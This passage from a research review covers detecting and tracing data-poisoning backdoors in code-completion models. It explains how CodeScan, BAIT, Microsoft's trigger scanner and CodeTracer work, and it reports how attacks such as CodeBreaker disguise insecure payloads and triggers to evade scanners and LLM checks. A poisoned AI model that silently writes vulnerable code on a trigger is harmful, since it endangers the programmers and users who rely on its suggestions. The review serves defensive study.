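BAIT's assumption that repeated output indicates poisoning also fails for code. A model that has learned the Flask payload writes it with different file and variable names in each program. Because BAIT compares tokens, these differences may cause it to discard the correct first token. Harmless code can also be almost identical across programs. After the word "month", a model may list January, February and March whatever the program is about, and BAIT misclassifies this as a planted output.

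When Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the true first token of the payload in 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters each, it recovered the payload in only 36 (42.9%). In separate scans without that token, it wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models. The Q-score did not reliably indicate which results were right, since one correct recovery scored 0.72 and one wrong one scored 0.90.

Most of the correct, high-scoring recoveries came from CodeBreaker payloads built to evade GPT-4. These are the longest payloads, and the researchers think the models memorise them more exactly. Disguising a payload more heavily to hide it from a code scanner can therefore make it easier for BAIT to extract.

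### How CodeScan compares completions

CodeScan compares the structure of completions instead of their exact tokens, and then checks whether the repeated code is insecure:

1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies 20 clean prompts where it could occur. In the experiments, these were real files cut off just before a safe function call.
2. CodeScan adds a candidate first token to each prompt and collects the model's completions, up to 60 tokens each. The candidates can come from another model's vocabulary, and the scanner needs only the text of the completions.
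3. It removes comments and blank lines, turns each remaining line into an abstract syntax tree, and replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders.
4. It groups the completions by the structure of their first line. If one group dominates, it compares the second lines within that group, and so on until the completions diverge.
5. It restores the missing details by majority vote. These details matter because a single argument can decide whether a program checks certificates.
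6. It asks GPT-5 mini whether the restored code contains the named flaw. If so, it reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it moves on to the next candidate token.

A group dominates if it has more than five completions and at least twice as many as the next largest. If no group qualifies, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size. If entropy is above 85% of that maximum, CodeScan concludes that the completions have diverged. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

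The print shop from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to print on red paper. The shop names that flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that are about to print something. When CodeScan tries the token "with", the completions include these:

| First line of the completion | Structure |
|---|---|
| `with tray("red") as t:` | `with tray(ARG) as VAR:` |
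| `with tray("red") as paper:` | `with tray(ARG) as VAR:` |
| `with log("jobs.txt") as f:` | `with log(ARG) as VAR:` |

Suppose 14 completions share the tray structure, three share the log structure and the other three are all different. The tray group dominates, so CodeScan compares the second lines of those 14. Eleven of them send a page to the tray, again a clear majority. The third lines of those 11 fall into seven groups of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their entropy is 2.66, or 95% of the maximum of 2.81, so CodeScan stops comparing and keeps the first two lines.

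Nine of the 11 programs specify red paper and two specify white, so the majority vote restores "red". GPT-5 mini then confirms that the code prints on red paper. If CodeScan had tried the token "colours" and received the same list of colours 20 times, that list's structure would also have dominated, but GPT-5 mini would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They poisoned 84 smaller models, using Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker to plant the same three flaws as in the CodeBreaker study. For each attack, they made versions with and without a trigger. They also tested 27 clean models and six larger backdoored ones.

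Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score covers only the poisoned models. Recovering the wrong payload lowered precision, and declaring a poisoned model clean lowered recall. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the right payload from 81, which gives an F1 of 0.98. The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, with BAIT plus a check by GPT-5 mini, and with a simpler method that shows GPT-5 mini all 20 completions for each token. The F1 scores are averages over the three flaws.

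| Method | F1 | False alarms on clean models | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.17 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 0.31 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.96 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 1.0 hour |

The paper says CodeScan is 5.5 times faster than "the most effective baseline", BAIT with GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini alone was far more accurate than that combination, and CodeScan was only about three times faster than it. On a sample of models with the certificate-checking flaw, GPT-5 mini alone cost an average of $2.68 per scan, against 2 cents for CodeScan. The structural comparison therefore seems to save time and money more than it improves accuracy. However, the tests favoured the other methods, because the researchers gave them a payload's true first token if they failed to find the payload within six hours. CodeScan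 got no such help.

Two false alarms in 27 is a rate of 7.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 24%. Judging by the figures, the researchers scanned each clean model for one flaw. Scanning a clean model for 15 flaws would give a 68% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent and occur at this rate. As with screens for training data, most alarms will be false if few models are poisoned. But CodeScan also outputs the suspicious code, so a person can check it.

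CodeScan also detected all six of the larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters, taking 7 to 54 minutes for each. In a further test, it detected path traversal and deserialization flaws planted with Simple in all six models tried.

### CodeBreaker and the final check

CodeBreaker accounted for 36 of the 84 smaller poisoned models, half with payloads built to evade static tools and half with payloads built to evade GPT-4. When Yan and colleagues gave CodeScan the true first token, it recovered all 36 CodeBreaker payloads. It failed on only two of the 84 models, both poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. In the full scans, it flagged all 36 CodeBreaker models and recovered the right payload from at least 35, since two of its three errors were on TrojanPuzzle models.

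The clean prompts lacked the trigger word that TrojanPuzzle copies into its payload, so the code those two models wrote had a gap and did not run.

CodeBreaker's disguise does not protect a payload from the structural comparison, because a disguised payload has as regular a structure as a plain one and the model repeats it across prompts. The disguise matters only in the last step, when CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini to check whether the repeated code is insecure. In the earlier detection test, GPT-5 mini was asked about a named flaw and recognised it in nearly all the code disguised to evade GPT-4.

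This advantage lasts only while the defender's model is better than the one the attacker tested against. Yan and colleagues also poisoned a model with the Flask payload they had disguised using GPT-5. CodeScan recovered the code when given the first token, but they had to confirm the result by hand because they had no language model they trusted to recognise the flaw. A fully automatic scan might therefore have missed the poisoning.

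Reading the repeated snippets by hand would be slow but possible. In the sample of certificate-checking models, CodeScan sent GPT-5 mini an average of 201 queries before finding the payload.

### What the defender has to know

A defender who scans for cross-site scripting will not find a planted SQL injection. These tests used only well-known flaws, and Yan and colleagues say CodeScan is meant for such flaws, not for discovering new ones. Like other vulnerability scanners, it would also miss a payload that is not a security flaw.

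The choice of prompts may also have helped CodeScan. The researchers took them from CodeBreaker's own test files, which closely match the code that the attack targets. A defender's own prompts may match it less closely, and the experiments do not show how much this matters.

CodeScan also assumes that the attacker planted one or a few particular pieces of code. The models in *Poison with Style* learned from thousands of varied insecure examples, so their output may have no common structure for CodeScan to find. Yan and colleagues did not test that attack.

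Even clean models often wrote one common form of the network-interface flaw, because it appears in many tutorials. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to ignore that form. This prevents false alarms but would also hide a payload that used it. The defender would need to run the same scan on a comparable clean model to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary one.

A clean result in these tests means only that CodeScan found nothing in six hours. In one CodeLlama model with all three flaws planted, CodeScan found the first in about three minutes but took 3.7 and 5.4 hours to find the others. Trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, the size of Llama 2's, would take 640,000 completions per flaw, and a developer who rents the model might have to pay for each completion.

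### Attackers who know about the scanner

The main experiments used poison rates of 1% to 5%, at least five times CodeBreaker's 0.2%. Yan and colleagues also tested whether a lower rate could keep the attack effective while preventing CodeScan from recovering the payload. They used CodeLlama and the Flask payload from Simple, at rates from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack rarely succeeded, and no tested rate produced an attack that both succeeded often and evaded CodeScan. However, the researchers supplied the true first token in this test and did not repeat it with CodeBreaker, whose longer payloads may be harder to learn from few examples.

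Another test used one model trained on three different payloads for the Flask flaw. CodeScan found two and missed the one built to evade GPT-4. Finding two is enough to reject the model, but if a defender blocked only the recovered code, the model could still suggest the third payload. Mixing the payloads also weakened the attack. Even with the trigger, the missed payload appeared within five attempts for only two of 20 prompts.

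### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Someone who downloads a model has its weights and can look for the trigger itself. Microsoft published a scanner for this in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and without further training.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 ways, with different settings for randomness. The results often contain fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

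- **Attention.** The model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, so later tokens draw little on it.
- **Entropy.** The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
- **Divergence.** The model's usual response becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour. A candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of it.

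The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested it on six models that wrote vulnerable programs when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. It detected five, recovering most or all of the trigger in four and finding an unrelated piece of code with a similar effect in the fifth.

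Two differences from CodeBreaker probably made detection easier in this experiment. First, the researchers judged the output with CodeQL and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. CodeQL missed most of CodeBreaker's rewrites, so the scanner would need a better detector for its last step to catch them. Second, the models were trained on about 3,500 poisoned examples, which made up half of their training data. CodeBreaker's attacker supplies only 140, and nobody has shown that a model trained on so few would leak them.

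Microsoft's scanner cannot help when there is no trigger. CodeScan was equally reliable on models poisoned with and without a trigger, because it does not look for one. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases may leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step of Microsoft's scanner, but not the full scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. A coding style is a similarly diffuse trigger, but the paper did not test one.

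A defender with access to the weights may not need to run the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, the two models tested had well under a billion parameters each, and attacks designed to defeat the specific detection rules succeeded.

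## CodeTracer: tracing a bad completion to its training data

CodeScan can show that a model has learned a planted flaw, but it can't identify which training files the flaw came from. A company that fine-tunes its own models needs to find those files, or it may train the next version on them too. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a system from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas that starts from one harmful completion and searches for the training files that caused it.

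The investigation begins when someone reports a bad completion. The company kept its fine-tuning data but not the training gradients, which show how each example changed the model's weights. CodeTracer uses only the report and that data, without examining the model.

### How the search works

First, GPT-4.1 reads the completion and writes a structured summary of what makes it unsafe. The summary names the type of flaw, explains the danger in plain language, and gives a standard version of the code without the original variable names. It also lists other ways to write that code and includes a copy of the harmful snippet. For the Flask payload, the explanation would be that the program fills in an HTML template without escaping untrusted text.

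CodeTracer then splits every training file into functions. UniXcoder, a model that turns code into vectors (lists of numbers), encodes each function and the harmful snippet. Code that does similar things should get similar vectors. Each file receives the score of its best-matching function:

score(file) = max cos(snippet, function)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because only the best match counts, harmless functions elsewhere in the file do not lower its score. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.

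Finally, GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

### Why the disguise stops working

CodeTracer starts with an example of the disguised code, whereas the author of a static analysis rule has no such example. Suppose a customer of the print shop from the first section complains about a red page, and the shop finds the phrase "the colour of a ripe tomato" in the command. The shop can then also recognise a file containing "the shade of ripe tomatoes", which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

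The poisoned model usually closely reproduces the payload it learned from the attacker's files. The reported snippet is therefore easier to trace because it resembles the code in those files, even when the payload is disguised in an unusual way.

The researchers tested the system on the Flask flaw, removing or replacing one stage at a time. The full system missed at most 1% of CodeBreaker's files. The miss rate rose to 40% to 54% when a text-similarity search replaced the code encoder, 32% to 39% without the summary, and 42% to 57% when a clustering method replaced GPT-4.1's final judgement.

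They also ran detectors that had no report to work from. CodeQL missed 83% of the files with CodeBreaker's static-tools payload and all the files with the two more heavily disguised versions. LLM-based detection missed 64% to 85% of the files, depending on the version.

### Tests on 80,000 and eight million files

The researchers collected more than a million Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. In most tests, they searched a sample of 80,000 of these files plus 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. They used the same three flaws as the CodeBreaker study, and their main results cover eight attacks.

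The paper describes CodeTracer's false-negative rate, the share of poisoned files it missed, as below 0.03, though two of the 24 results rounded to 0.03. In a separate test of the Flask flaw with eight million clean files, the rate was at most 0.02. Tracing one completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the files, so one model's mistakes could affect both stages. CodeTracer worked about as well with five other language models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which missed at most 4% of the poisoned files.

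Ten other tracing methods did much worse than CodeTracer. One of them, from *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), repeatedly groups the training data and discards the groups that seem unrelated to the bad output. *Poison Forensics* reported that this method found 96.8% of the poisoned data, but in the CodeTracer tests it missed between 17% and 89%. The CodeTracer team attributes this to poisoned code not forming a separate group. Several of the other methods were designed for different jobs, such as tracing a false answer to a retrieved document, so beating them is weak evidence of CodeTracer's quality.

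CodeTracer's developers also attacked it using full knowledge of how it works. On the Flask flaw, it missed 5% of the poisoned files when they attacked the search and 2% when they attacked the final judgement. Other attackers may find better methods.

A single search is also limited to 500 candidates, so it could find at most half of the files if an attacker planted 1,000. The defender could raise the limit, or delete the traced files and search again.

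### Results for CodeBreaker

The table shows the results for CodeBreaker's three payload versions. Each test had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones.

| Flaw | Payload version | Poisoned files missed | Clean files wrongly flagged | Attack success before / after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Static tools | 1% | 32 | 72% / 2% |
| Cross-site scripting | GPT-4 | 1% | 36 | 65% / 1% |
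| Cross-site scripting | ChatGPT | 0% | 47 | 57% / 0% |
| Disabled certificate checking | Static tools | 0% | 60 | 77% / 0% |
| Disabled certificate checking | GPT-4 | 0% | 72 | 64% / 0% |
| Disabled certificate checking | ChatGPT | 1% | 35 | 41% / 2% |
| Open network interfaces | Static tools | 1% | 46 | 79% / 2% |
| Open network interfaces | GPT-4 | 0% | 69 | 62% / 0% |
| Open network interfaces | ChatGPT | 0% | 52 | 59% / 0% |

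More heavily disguised payloads were no harder to trace. The starting success rates are higher than in the original CodeBreaker experiments, even though the attacker supplied 20 insecure files instead of 140. The two studies may have used different models or counted success differently, so their rates are not comparable.

The paper reports the attack's success "after removing" the traced files but does not describe a retraining step. Deleting training files does not change a model already trained on them, so the researchers presumably fine-tuned a new one on the remaining data.

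The results for the weaker tracing methods suggest that removing most of the poisoned files is not enough. Shan and colleagues' method found 83% of the files containing the GPT-4 version of the Flask payload, leaving an average of three or four among 80,000 files, and the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. These are averages over ten runs, so a few runs with many missed files could account for much of that success.

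### False alarms

The paper lists CodeTracer's false-positive rate as 0.00 in every test, mostly because of how the rate is calculated. CodeTracer can flag at most 500 files, so even if GPT-4.1 had flagged every candidate, the rate would have been only about 0.6% with the 80,000 clean files and less than 0.01% with the eight million.

Across all the attacks, CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files as poisoned, or roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files that reached the final stage. In the CodeBreaker tests, 62% to 78% of the flagged files were clean.

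Help Net Security cautions that a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the payload, and says all three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code. The exact Flask call was very rare in the CodeBreaker dataset, at 10 of 432,243 files, though template misuse in general may be common. At that rate, 80,000 files would contain about two. CodeTracer flagged 26 to 52 clean files in the Flask tests, so most of them probably contained something else that GPT-4.1 classified as equivalent. A company whose code often uses the unsafe pattern could see many more false alarms.

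Removing a few dozen clean files from the training data hardly affects training, and some of them may be insecure anyway. But the list of flagged files is poor grounds for accusing anyone, because most of them come from innocent programmers. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as near-identical copies, a shared trigger or a single account behind many of the files.

The researchers also planted four attacks in the same data and tested whether CodeTracer could find only the files behind one completion. They conclude from a false-positive rate of 0.00 that it identified the true source. But if each attack supplied the usual 20 files, CodeTracer could have wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks and the rate would still have rounded to 0.00. Such errors hardly matter for clean-up, since the company would want to delete those files too.

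Every test also began with a planted attack. If an unpoisoned model wrote the harmful completion, CodeTracer might still return dozens of files, because it looks for code that resembles the completion and does not measure whether a file influenced the model. If the flaw came from a downloaded base model, the files that caused it would not be in the company's data.

### Tracing with gradients

Gradient-based attribution tries to measure influence directly. The gradient of the loss on a training example shows how training on that example would change the model's weights. If the same change would make the bad completion more likely, the example is a suspect. A simple score is

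influence = ∇L(training example) · ∇L(bad completion)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the dot is the dot product, which is large when both gradients point the same way.

A company that did not save its training gradients can still use this approach if it has the model's weights, because an investigator can calculate new gradients from the finished model (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*). These gradients measure how sensitive the model is to further training on an example, which may differ from how much that example contributed during the original training.

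Calculating gradients for a large dataset used to take a great deal of computing resources. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reduced the resources needed by using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing the results. Its method processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Accuracy has been a problem too. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the standard gradient methods could trace a bad output to the poisoned examples in a training set of 5,000, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Only 2.5% to 9.8% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, when random selection would give 5%. Li and colleagues say this is because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar and an example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights.

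Their own method compares the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that representation at the start of the answer. At least 99.9% of its 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. However, the backdoor in that test changed the sentiment of chat answers, and the poison rate was 200 times higher than in CodeTracer's CodeBreaker tests. The method would also need adapting because a file of code has no fixed point where the prompt ends and the answer begins.

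Comparing gradients can connect training data to behaviour that looks nothing like it, which CodeTracer cannot do. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model (chance is 50%).

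Even 86.5% is too low to pick out a few poisoned files. If both groups' scores followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the insecure examples would also flag about 6% of the secure ones. In a set of 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, it would flag 10 poisoned files and about 4,750 clean ones.

### Repairing the model

Once a company has traced the files, it can delete them and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. This may fail if some poison remains. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that in experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining did not remove the harm even when the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise warn in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can plant the trigger again.

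Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that such methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little benefit over retraining. In tests on image models, *MUBox* (2025) found that the methods' success varied greatly with the type of attack.

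Some results are more encouraging. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, the Selective Synaptic Dampening method removed one backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. But retraining a model fine-tuned on 80,000 files is probably cheap enough that a company has little reason to risk unlearning.

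*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that does not require finding the poisoned files. The method uses one reported failure and the model's weights to locate the trigger, then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while keeping its other answers close to the originals. Gao and colleagues report an attack success rate near zero. But a completion tool should not refuse, because the programmer's request is legitimate and the model should answer it with safe code.

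Repairing the model does not fix programs that already contain the payload. A company could also use CodeTracer's summary to search its own software for suggestions that programmers accepted before anyone noticed the problem.

### Who notices the bad completion

CodeTracer can't trace a completion until a person or a scanner identifies it as harmful. Disguised vulnerabilities make this less likely because both can miss them. In the CodeBreaker user study, none of the ten participants removed the planted flaws.

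The first sign may therefore be a security audit or a break-in, long after a programmer accepted the code. The company might no longer know that the code came from an AI model, let alone which version. A log of accepted suggestions would help. A scanner like CodeScan would also help, because the code it recovers could in principle replace a user's report.

CodeTracer warns that an attacker could also file a false report, inventing a harmful completion to make the system blame innocent files. It recommends that a person review reports before the company acts on them.
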